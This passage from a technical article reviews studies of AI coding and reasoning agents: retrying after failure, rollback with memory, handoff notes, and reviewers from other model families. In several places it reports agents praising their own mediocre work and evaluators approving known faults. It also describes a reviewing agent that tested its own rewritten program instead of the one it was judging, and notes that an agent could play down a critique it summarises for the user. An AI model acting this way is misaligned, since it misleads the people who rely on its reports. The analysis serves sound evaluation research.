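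A web design experiment by the same engineer comes closer to the problem. One agent built a page and another scored and critiqued it, for 5 to 15 rounds. After each round, the first agent had to choose between refining its design and switching to a completely different one. By the ninth round, it had a polished, conventional page for a fictional Dutch art museum. In the tenth, it scrapped that page and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms. The explicit instruction to reconsider may have helped, but this is only one example, and the abandoned design was not wrong.

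### An evaluator that uses the application

Anthropic also found that agents praised their own work even when it was mediocre, so the engineer had a separate agent judge it. In this system, a planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator tested the result.

The evaluator clicked through the running application in a browser, as a user would, and also checked the database and the program's other interfaces. Before the generator wrote each part, the two agents agreed on what would count as finished. For one part, which included a level editor for games, they listed 27 criteria. If any of the evaluator's grades fell below a fixed threshold, the generator received a report of the faults and had to try again.

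The evaluator was still lenient, even though using the application gave it evidence that did not depend on the generator's account of its work. In early runs, it found real faults, then decided they were not serious and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed bugs in unusual cases. The evaluator had not written the code, so it was not defending its own work. Anthropic attributes the leniency to a general tendency of language models to be generous towards model-generated text and code.

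Over several rounds, the engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions to correct them. Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. Even after the tuning, the evaluator missed some layout problems and some bugs in deeply nested features. Tuning a reviewer to be harsher also risks making it reject good work, and Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened.

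Using Opus 4.5, the engineer gave the same one-sentence request, for a tool that makes retro video games, to a single agent and to the full system. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on screen but did not respond to the controls. The full system produced a working game at more than 20 times the cost. The improvement can't be attributed to the evaluator alone, because the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features and split the work into ten stages.

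With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the stages and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. For tasks that the model could do reliably alone, the evaluator became "unnecessary overhead". It still helped on harder work. During a four-hour, $124 build of a music production program, it reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button did not capture sound. Both results are consistent with the break-even rule for reviewers.

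### Yang's model of contaminated retries

Anthropic did not measure whether an agent does worse when it retries a task with a failed attempt still in its context. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, May 2026) proposed a mathematical model of that situation.

In the model, a task has T steps, and an attempt succeeds only if every step does. On the first attempt, each step fails with probability ε₀, so the attempt succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ. If it fails, it contaminates the context and raises the failure rate per step to ε₁, so every later attempt succeeds with the lower probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ. Further failures don't make the contamination worse.

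The chance of success within K attempts follows in three steps:

1. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and fails with probability 1 − p₀.
2. If it fails, K − 1 attempts remain. All of them fail with probability (1 − p₁)^(K−1), so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1).
3. The total is therefore p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)].

Yang applied this formula to a commercial coding agent. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* gives its success rate on 500 real software issues as 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. With p₀ = 0.761, p₁ = 0.113 and K = 3, the formula gives:

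0.761 + 0.239 × (1 − 0.887²) = 0.761 + 0.239 × 0.213 = 0.812

If the agent had instead made three independent attempts, each with a clean context and a 76.1% chance of success, it would have had a 1.4% chance (0.239³) of failing all three, and so a 98.6% success rate. Yang concludes that clearing the context before a retry is always beneficial.

The printed proof of that conclusion contains a sign slip. It states that p₁ is greater than p₀, which contradicts the model's own assumption, and derives a negative difference where a positive one is needed. The result can be derived correctly as follows:

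1. With clean restarts, the chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p₀)^K.
2. With contamination, it is (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1).
3. Clean restarts therefore raise the success rate by (1 − p₀)[(1 − p₁)^(K−1) − (1 − p₀)^(K−1)].
4. Because p₁ is less than p₀, 1 − p₁ is greater than 1 − p₀, and the difference is positive whenever K is at least 2.

For Verdent's figures, the difference is 0.239 × (0.887² − 0.239²), or 0.174. But the benefit of removing a failed attempt follows from the model's assumption that leaving it in the context makes the next attempt worse. Evidence for that assumption has to come from the data.

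### Why the fit does not establish contamination

Yang reports that the model fits Verdent's result with an error below 0.001, but this close fit was expected, because Yang calculated p₁ by setting the formula equal to that result, 0.812, and solving. Some value of p₁ would fit any three-attempt success rate from 0.761 up to 1 equally well. A test of the model would use the calculated p₁ to predict a result not used in the calculation, such as the success rate within five attempts.

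Assuming that every task has eight steps, Yang also calculates that contamination makes each step 7.1 times as likely to fail. If every task had one step, the same success rates would give a ratio of 3.7.

Verdent's contexts may not have been contaminated. Verdent describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but does not say whether each failed attempt stayed in the context for the next one.

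Differences in difficulty between issues can produce the same figures without any contamination, in which case clearing the context would gain nothing. For example, the agent might have no chance of solving 18.8% of the issues and a 93.7% chance of solving each of the others on every attempt. It would then solve 0.812 × 0.937, or 76.1%, of the issues on the first attempt and nearly all the solvable ones, or 81.2% of the total, within three attempts.

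Yang's comparison supports this explanation. In *Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer* (2025), Applis, Jiang and colleagues tested USEagent, a coding agent that Yang describes as making fresh, independent retries. It solved about a third of its tasks on the first attempt. If later attempts had succeeded independently at the same rate, it would have solved 86.7% of the tasks within five attempts, but it solved 49.5%. A second agent, OpenHands, solved 44.1%, compared with 79.0% predicted by the same calculation.

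Applying the contaminated-retry formula to USEagent gives a p₁ of about 0.07, down from a p₀ of 0.33. That would indicate severe contamination, even though the agent started each attempt clean. Yang attributes the USEagent and OpenHands shortfalls to differences in task difficulty, and acknowledges that the model leaves these out. Such differences could also explain Verdent's shortfall.

Applis and colleagues report that USEagent's first-attempt success rate varied widely by task type, from 6.0% for writing a missing piece of code to 45.6% for fixing reported issues. Calculating the five-attempt prediction separately for each type lowers it from 86.7% to about 78%. Differences in difficulty within each type probably explain much of the remaining gap. The team also set the model to choose its most probable output at each step, which would make repeated attempts more alike. They measured five-attempt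 success on a sample of 295 tasks instead of all 1,271, so the two rates don't come from quite the same set.

Bug difficulty also complicates an earlier argument for restarts. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) had 18 models repeatedly debug their own programs. Most models lost 60 to 80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts, and Adnan and Kuhn proposed a "fresh start" in which the model sees only the original problem. However, bugs that survive two rounds of repair tend to be harder than those fixed in the first, so the success rate would fall even if the earlier attempts in the context did no harm.

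Cheng and colleagues' experiments with wrong drafts are better evidence than Yang's calculation that a failed attempt can harm the next one. We can't use the calculation to work out how much of a coding agent's shortfall this harm causes.

### When a clean restart repeats the mistake

A reset also removes the record of what did not work. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied this with six very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) that called tools or repaired short programs.

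Gumaan measured how having a failed tool call and its error message in the context changed the probability that a model would repeat the call. Among four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that 83% of the effect came from the text of the call itself. The models were copying the call from their context, and the error message did little to prevent this.

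Deleting the failed call and retrying with a clean context made exact repeats 2.6 times as frequent and did not change how many tasks succeeded, even though the probability test seems to support this approach. The models always chose their most probable output, so restoring the context that had produced the mistake produced it again. The two results are compatible because Gumaan supplied the failed calls in the probability test, and the models would not have chosen those calls themselves.

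Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong worked better, removing 76% of the increase and eliminating exact repeats. An instruction not to repeat the call did not help. Gumaan concludes that the context must change after a failure, but that the change should not consist of adding the failed action.

Larger agents' outputs usually involve some randomness, so a clean restart is less likely to reproduce a mistake word for word. They can still return to the same theory if the first clue they read points to it, as the payment agent would after opening the memory alert again.

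*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that some practitioners recommend keeping failed actions in the context so that the model can see what went wrong. This record also helps when a failure is temporary and the agent should repeat the call. Without it, the agent would treat the second attempt as its first.

### Rolling back and keeping a lesson

A framework can discard a failed path while keeping a summary of what the agent learned from it. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), Yu, Yao and colleagues describe a system that does this and also undoes the agent's changes to its environment. It works as follows:

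1. Before each action, the framework saves the agent's context and the state of the environment.
2. A reviewer inspects the attempt whenever the agent asks to go back, and otherwise every four to eight steps.
3. If the reviewer decides that the attempt has become unproductive, a selector looks for the latest saved point from which the agent could avoid the failure.
4. The system records facts about the environment, goals the agent reached and reasons for the failure in a separate memory.
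5. The framework restores the saved point and adds the memory to the agent's instructions.

The same model fills every role. In one household simulation, the agent had to put a soap bottle on a toilet but moved a spray bottle there instead. The rollback undid the move, but the memory still listed the contents of three cabinets, so the agent searched a new countertop and found the soap bottle.

Yu and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and tested each version on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. The table shows the share of 271 tasks that each version completed.

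| Version | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without recovery | 31.37% | 70.11% |
| Lesson without rollback | 33.95% | 75.64% |
| Rollback without lesson | 35.42% | 74.17% |
| Full restart with lesson | 35.79% | 71.59% |
| Selected rollback with lesson | 36.67% | 79.70% |

With the larger model, a full restart was only slightly better than no recovery at all, and worse than giving the agent a lesson and letting it continue. It also took an average of 49 steps per task, compared with 39 for the selected rollback, because the agent had to redo sound work. With the smaller model, the recovery methods differed by less than three points. The larger model's four-point gap between the full system and the lesson alone amounts to 11 tasks, and some of it could be due to chance. With a third model, DeepSeek-V3, the gap was about six points.

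Some of these gains come from restoring the environment rather than breaking fixation. In ScienceWorld, an action can use up a material or leave the agent in the wrong room, and a rollback undoes that even if the agent's thinking stays the same. In one case, the agent tried to pick up a battery that was in another room, got a message that the command was not recognised, and blamed its wording. After the rollback returned it to the right room, the identical command worked, although the lesson in its memory was still about wording.

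The scheduled reviews matter for fixation because an agent that believes its theory has little reason to ask for a restart. With Qwen3.8-27B, the system completed 73.43% of tasks when only the agent could request a review. In one test with an old spreadsheet file, the agent tried several programs that were not installed and never asked to roll back. A scheduled review ended the attempt, and the agent then used a basic text command to read the food names it needed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might have found this method without a rollback.

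A simpler trigger is the length of the attempt. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained a web search agent with a reset that triggers after the agent has written 32,768 tokens without giving a final answer. The reset can happen up to three times, and each time the agent keeps only its instructions and the question.

| Benchmark | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| XBench | 59.8% | 57.5% |
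| WebWalkerQA | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 38.5% | 40.4% |

The average effect is close to zero. Length is a poor sign of fixation, since a long search may be making progress and a short one may already have settled on a wrong answer. The resets also affected what the model learned, making its longest responses less common even in tests with resets switched off. The accuracy figures therefore don't isolate the effect of restarting during a search.

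### Handoff notes that carry the wrong theory

If the note contains the theory that caused the failure, a restarted agent may adopt that theory again. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel first, and because it could hold only one object, every later attempt to pick something up failed with the message "Nothing happens." The system misread the cause and recorded in its memory that the cloth could not be picked up.

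The first rollbacks returned the agent to a point where it was already holding the towel. The fourth returned it to the beginning, when its hand was empty and it could have taken the cloth. But the memory still listed the cloth as unusable, and the agent picked up the towel again. It ran out of steps after nine rollbacks.

In another failure, an agent had to make red paper and found a recipe, which was to mix paper with red paint. When its first attempt to pick up the paper failed, the system recorded that the agent needed the correct name or method. Over 14 rollbacks, the agent tried 39 ways of referring to the paper and read the recipe 13 times, but it never used the "mix" command.

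The researchers chose these cases to illustrate failures and allowed longer runs than in their main tests, so the cases do not show how common such errors are. The system already had rules to prevent these errors. The instructions for writing the memory required a condition for every failure and banned sweeping claims, because the agent would treat "X does not work" as a ban on X everywhere in its next attempt. The reviewer's instructions also included the rule "Rollback cannot fix a belief," which left the memory to correct the agent's beliefs. This fails when the memory is the source of the error.

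Unfinished work can have the same effect as a note. Applis and colleagues gave USEagent 100 issues, each with a patch from an earlier failed attempt. The agent often tried to improve the patch instead of discarding it, even when it changed the wrong part of the program. It solved only 8% of these issues. The patch is not the only explanation for the low score, since the issues were harder than average: earlier agents had failed on them.

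Clearing the context leaves the agent's changes to the outside world in place. If the payment agent restarted after doubling the memory limit, the new agent might see the higher limit and assume the company's engineers had chosen it deliberately. A rollback could restore the old limit but not recall an email the agent had sent to customers.

Handoff files are especially risky when they list next steps, as Anthropic's did. An instruction like "Raise the memory limit again" also implies that memory is the cause of the problem. Anthropic avoided a similar problem by telling its planner to describe the product and leave out detailed technical choices, because a mistake in the specification would spread to everything built from it. A handoff note could likewise include only observations and results, such as that payments still failed after the agent doubled the limit.

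Many methods of shortening a context keep the agent's interpretation but drop the evidence. Nong and colleagues' search agent keeps all its own reasoning but deletes every tool result except the latest five. This raised accuracy on all three benchmarks. But in 11 of the 55 searches where a deleted result had contained evidence for the answer, the agent's reasoning had not preserved that evidence. All 11 searches had more than 40 tool calls. A fixated agent might lose more, because it may never have written down a fact that seemed irrelevant to its theory.

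Keeping a complete log outside the context makes such losses reversible. In Anthropic's later hosted service for agents, the framework stores every event permanently, and an agent can reread the events leading up to a particular action. A restarted payment agent could look up the failed database connections at 00:00 even if the handoff note left them out. But it would still need a reason to look there, which it wouldn't get from a note that lists memory as the cause.

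## A reviewer from another model family

Unlike a restarted agent, a reviewer from another model family has different weights from the original agent. In April 2026, GitHub added such a reviewer, called Rubber Duck, to Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. When the agent ran on a Claude model, the reviewer ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GitHub reasoned that a model reviewing its own work is limited by the biases and blind spots of its training.

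### GitHub's Rubber Duck

The agent can call Rubber Duck at four points:

- After it drafts a plan. GitHub expects the largest benefit here, because all the later work builds on the plan.
- After it writes a complex piece of code.
- After it writes tests but before it runs them, since flawed tests could pass and give false reassurance.
- When it is stuck in a loop or can't make progress.

The user can also ask for a critique at any time. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the agent gives the reviewer its plan, code or tests, and the reviewer can read the rest of the code but can't edit it. The reviewer sorts its concerns into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions. The agent then decides what to do about them.

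The call for help when stuck is aimed most directly at fixation. GitHub describes it as a way to get an independent analysis after repeated failures, rather than trying the same approach again. However, the agent has to recognise that it is stuck, and a fixated agent may not. The other three calls don't require the agent to doubt itself, although it still judges whether the work is complex enough to need a review. The plan it sends may also pass its theory on to the reviewer.

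GitHub tested Rubber Duck on SWE-bench Pro. Adding the GPT-5.4 reviewer to Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet's score and that of the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 working alone. If the two models' scores are close, that percentage can be large even when the reviewer adds few points.

GitHub's post doesn't give the three scores. On problems that spanned at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher with the reviewer, and on the hardest problems it scored 4.8% higher. GitHub noticed that Rubber Duck helped more on difficult problems, so the gain across the whole benchmark was probably no more than 3.8 points. In that case, the gap between Sonnet and Opus was at most 3.8/0.747, or about 5 points.

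GitHub did not report a test with a fresh Claude instance as the reviewer, so its results do not separate the effect of using a different model family from the effect of a second look. Testing a fresh Sonnet reviewer would show how much a second look helps on its own, and testing a fresh Opus reviewer would show how much a stronger model from the same family adds.

The published examples don't settle this either. In one, the agent planned a scheduler that would have exited immediately after starting, without running any jobs. In another, a loop overwrote the same entry on each pass, which dropped three of four search categories without an error message. A fresh Claude instance might have noticed these faults too. Both were also oversights, and GitHub doesn't describe the agent defending them against contrary evidence.

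In May, GitHub extended Rubber Duck to sessions running on GPT models, with Claude as the reviewer, and upgraded the reviewer for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5. GitHub (2026) made the feature generally available in June. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* describes a system that reused the pattern in September and chooses among several ways of combining models. In one, a model drafts a solution, a critic from another family reviews it without tools, and the first model revises it once. GitHub published results only for the whole system, so they don't show what the critic contributed.

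*GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a later GitHub test of reviewers on 219 proposed changes to open-source projects. At $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%. The budgets were equal, so extra spending can't explain the difference. This is better evidence for mixing families than the Rubber Duck figures, though it concerns bugs in proposed code and not an agent's attachment to a theory.

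### Three reviewers for the same answers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, included the same-model reviewer that GitHub's launch test lacked. The experiment had three steps:

1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each. All had numerical answers, so a program could mark them.
2. Each of three reviewers read the problem and Gemini's solution, then accepted or rejected it and wrote a critique. None saw the correct answer.
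3. After a rejection, Gemini received its solution and the critique and revised its answer once.

Three reviewers judged the same 100 solutions: another call to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, and Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems itself.

| Reviewer | Final accuracy | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Repairs per rejection |
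|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | | | |
| Same model | 58% | 85% | 35% | 9 of 59 (15%) |
| Cross-family (gpt-oss-20b) | 64% | 56% | 2% | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Weak model (Llama-3.1-8B) | 52% | 4% | 0% | 0 of 2 |

Tanveer calls the same-model condition "self-review", but the reviewer was a separate call that saw only the problem and the solution. It therefore had a fresh context, without the conversation that produces self-attribution bias. A fresh context alone did not make its judgement accurate, though. It was too strict and rejected more than a third of the correct answers.

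Tanveer contrasts this harshness with the self-preference that others have found in model judges. But the reviewer didn't judge any other model's solutions, so it might have been just as harsh on those.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a reviewer's rejection indicates that an answer is wrong. The same-model reviewer rejected 85% of wrong answers and 35% of right ones, so it was about 2.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. For the cross-family reviewer, the ratio was about 29, although that figure depends on a single false rejection.

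Some of the same-model reviewer's objections sounded expert. Gemini had correctly answered 17 to one problem. The reviewer objected that 17 sets of three points would not always form 17 distinct circles, and cited a theorem about circles in triangles. Gemini accepted the objection and changed its answer to 7. On a problem about placing bishops on a chessboard, the reviewer asserted, without justification, a formula that gave 42, when the correct answer was 38. Llama tended to make the opposite mistake of approving wrong solutions. It praised one and repeated its reasoning, endorsing an answer of 6 when the correct answer was 133.

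The same-model reviewer's critiques led Gemini to repair 9 of its 48 wrong answers and damage 3 of its 52 right ones, a net gain of six. At the same rates, a solver that started at 90% accuracy would fall to about 87%. The cross-family reviewer's critiques damaged no answers, but with only 52 right answers in the sample, the true damage rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%. A rate of 5% would outweigh the repairs for a solver that was right 90% of the time.

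### Different family or better reviewer

The reviewers in Tanveer's experiment differed in capability as well as family. Llama, which is also from a different family than Gemini, caught only two of 48 errors, so a different family is not enough by itself. Tanveer attributes the differences in rejections to capability, but each reviewer came from a different family, so the design can't isolate capability either. Adding a stronger and a weaker Gemini reviewer would help separate the effects of family and capability.

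The amount of reasoning may also matter. Review by gpt-oss-20b added 2,844 tokens per problem, compared with 1,539 for the same-model reviewer. It led to fewer than half as many revisions, so the reviews themselves were probably much longer. The total of 3,511 tokens per problem would have been enough for about five independent solutions from Gemini, but Tanveer did not compare review with a vote among such solutions.

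In a first run, a limit on tokens per minute left 29% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews empty. To shorten the input, Tanveer showed all the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, with a note that earlier steps were missing. The same-model reviewer may have falsely rejected some solutions because of these missing steps. The change also affected Llama, which had returned mostly empty text before and returned fluent approvals afterwards.

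Even with the shorter input, 16% of the cross-family reviews were unreadable, and the program counted them as acceptances. Some of them may have been rejections, so the reviewer may have caught more errors and falsely rejected more correct answers than the table shows.

The six-point difference in final accuracy between the two main reviewers was not statistically significant (p = 0.238), but the difference in false rejections was much clearer. The same-model reviewer rejected 17 correct answers that the cross-family reviewer accepted, and the reverse never happened.

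A stronger reviewer from the same model family can make fewer false rejections. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compares two pairs of reviewers, each with a stronger and a weaker model from the same developer. The stronger models rejected 3.8% and 9.4% of correct programs, while the weaker ones rejected 18.6% and 18.4%. Capability is therefore a plausible explanation for at least part of Tanveer's result.

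The same study describes a coding agent that could run the programs it reviewed. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. It used commands in 171 reviews, all of which ended in rejection. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that, instead of testing the one it was judging.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two strong models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 116 medium and hard programming problems. Each model wrote programs, then reviewed both its own and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the program but could not run any code.

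| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Repaired | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

The cross-family reviewer did better than the same-model reviewer on GPT's programs but significantly worse on Claude's. Claude had the better result as reviewer in both cases, and it was also the better writer. The pattern therefore fits a difference in ability more easily than a benefit from mixing families, which should have helped both writers.

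When GPT reviewed its own work in a separate call, it achieved about 70% of the total gain it got from Claude's review. Some of the gain from Claude's review had nothing to do with reasoning. In one case, Claude repaired a program by removing formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading it. Xiang and colleagues did not count how many repairs were of this kind.

Their reviewer was also unusual in returning a final program instead of a critique. The writer had no chance to ignore it, so its mistakes took effect along with its corrections. On one problem, GPT replaced Claude's working method for tracking medians with one that failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether a program needs changing before it writes anything.

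Because the reviewer could rewrite everything, it could also have solved the problem from the start. Claude alone passed 91.4% of the problems at $0.23 each, while GPT's drafts with Claude's review passed 89.7% at $0.44 each. A developer with access to both models would have done at least as well by giving Claude the problem directly, at about half the cost.

Ability and family are also hard to separate when the reviewer only reports faults. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the 30 artefacts from *Cross-Context Review* to three models from other developers. Given only the artefact, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.0% and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.0%. None of these differed significantly from the 28.6% that the fresh Claude reviewer had scored.

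One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. But on the 29 artefacts where all the reviews worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing a weaker reviewer with a stronger one would therefore explain much of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews.

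A reviewer from another family may also lack knowledge that the author has. Song used a keyword search to classify the cross-family reviewers' 1,995 findings that matched no planted error. In 136, the reviewer appeared to have called a feature or tool non-existent because it lacked knowledge of that feature or tool. An agent that accepted such a finding might remove something that worked.

### From a rejection to a right answer

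In Tanveer's experiment, the same-model reviewer rejected 18 correct answers. Gemini kept 15 of them and changed the other three, all to wrong answers. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, its final accuracy would have been 43%, well below the 52% it achieved without a review. Counting only the three damaged answers would therefore make this reviewer seem much safer than it was.

Tanveer attributes the 15 unchanged answers to "revision inertia", but Gemini usually changed its answer when it was wrong. Of the answers that the same-model reviewer rejected, Gemini revised 32 of the 41 wrong ones (78%) and 17% of the right ones. Perhaps it solved each problem again and reached right answers more consistently than wrong ones.

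Some of the repairs in Tanveer's experiment may have come from the second attempt rather than the critique. An experimenter could test this by telling the solver to try again without criticism, but Tanveer's experiment had no such condition.

When Gemini changed a wrong answer after review, it often gave another wrong answer. After same-model review, it changed 32 wrong answers and got nine of them right. After cross-family review, it changed 24 and got half of them right. The higher success rate with cross-family critiques could be due to chance (p = 0.096).

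Tanveer builds on two studies of the steps between finding an error and correcting it. One of them, *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026), tested debate and self-review on mathematics and science questions, using models from several developers. It treated any change of answer as a sign that the model had detected a problem. Across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, 53% to 94% of the changed answers were wrong. Calculated the same way, Tanveer's figures are 74% for the same-model reviewer and 50% for the cross-family one.

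A high rate of changes to wrong answers doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy the same. When instances of GPT-4.1 debated competition mathematics problems, 84% of their changes ended in a wrong answer, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Nilayam and colleagues suggest that counting votes across the instances may have contributed to the gain.

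By contrast, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by two points when it reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions. It changed about 22% of its answers, and about a third of the changes ended in a right answer. Since overall accuracy fell, the model must have changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This conflicts with the paper's statement that fewer than 2% of all changes started from a correct answer. If that were true here, accuracy would have risen by about seven points.

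The other study tests whether a solver acts on good advice. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems on 4,181 olympiad problems, with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in every role. One was a pipeline in which a planner broke the problem down, a solver wrote an answer and a reviewer sent back criticism. The other was a group discussion in which three instances worked on a shared answer and submitted it only when all of them approved.

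| Measure | Pipeline with a reviewer | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repairs guided by a reviewer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept despite a false warning | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline reviewer's warnings were correct more often than the group's, but the solver usually ignored them. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline still submitted the old one. The group acted on far more of its useful critiques, partly because its rules required everyone's approval, but it also accepted false warnings more often. The two systems differed in several other ways, and the group used about 50% more tokens, so acting on more critiques may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

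Yang and colleagues tried two ways of making the pipeline's solver pay more attention to critiques. One, requiring it to acknowledge the critique, backfired. The solver could acknowledge a critique without changing its answer. Under this requirement, useful critiques changed the next answer only 17.5% of the time, and final accuracy fell to 82.5%.

Placing the critique directly in the solver's working context raised final accuracy to 86.3%. Uptake was 22.7%, higher than with forced acknowledgement but lower than in the original pipeline, so the small accuracy gain is weak evidence that solvers follow advice more often when they receive it more directly.

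With Rubber Duck, as with Devin Review, the agent under review decides which criticisms to accept. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent normally shows the user a summary of the critique instead of the full text. A fixated agent could therefore play down a valid objection without the user noticing. GitHub's launch results don't include how often the agent changed its plan after a critique, or how often those changes were right.

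## How far different models make the same mistakes

A reviewer from another model family may still share some of the agent's blind spots, so both tend to make or miss the same errors. Suppose an agent reaches the wrong conclusion in 20 of 100 cases. A reviewer that misses 30% of errors lets 6 of the 20 through. If shared blind spots raise its miss rate on this agent's errors to 80%, it lets 16 through. A developer who tested the reviewer on errors from another source might measure the 30% rate and not notice the shared blind spots.

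Few experiments measure how often an agent and its reviewer make the same mistakes. Most studies of shared errors have several models judge a set of short items and count how often they are wrong on the same item.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference. In this task, a judge decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "the dog is asleep" contradicts "the dog is running along the beach". Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets. MNLI and SNLI use this task, while AlphaNLI asks which of two hypotheses is more plausible. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

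Kohli summarised the panel by its effective sample size, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information. The formula comes from the variance of an average:

1. Score each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let v be the variance of a judge's score and r the average correlation between two judges' scores.
2. If n judges err independently, the variance of their average score is v/n.
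3. If their errors are correlated, the variance is (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).
4. A panel of m independent judges would have a variance of v/m. Setting this equal to the previous expression gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

On MNLI, the average correlation across the 36 pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of similarly correlated judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. On RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two responses, Kohli found a correlation of about 0.44, which makes nine judges worth about two votes.

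Effective sample size describes the variance of the average error but doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. To estimate that accuracy, Kohli simulated judges who had the same error rates as the real ones but voted independently. The simulation grouped items into three difficulty levels by how much the human labellers disagreed, and used each judge's own pattern of mistakes at each level.

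| Collection | Independent votes, simulated | Actual panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The panel fell short of independent voting by about 8 to 22 percentage points. The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other two collections, but a developer can identify that judge only by checking answers against trusted labels. On MNLI, the average judge scored 67.5%, so the panel did better than a randomly chosen judge would on average.

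Better methods of combining the votes hardly helped. Kohli tried one that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes and another that gives more weight to judges that scored well on labelled items. These closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. A third method, which weighted judges using the correlations between them, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation on MNLI from 0.391 to 0.456.

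All nine judges also gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, the expected rate would be about 0.02%.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

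### Choosing the same wrong answer

A developer who compares two models' answers can notice an error when the models disagree, but not when both give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the published answers of 71 models on Helm and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard, two collections of multiple-choice results. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with the 33% and 13% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options.

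The researchers then looked for traits that predict this agreement. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same base architecture or of similar size. More accurate pairs also agreed more often. On Helm, the fitted equation predicts 13.5 points more agreement when two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 2.2 points more when they share a company. On Hugging Face, it predicts 5.0 points more for accuracy and 6.6 for sharing a company.

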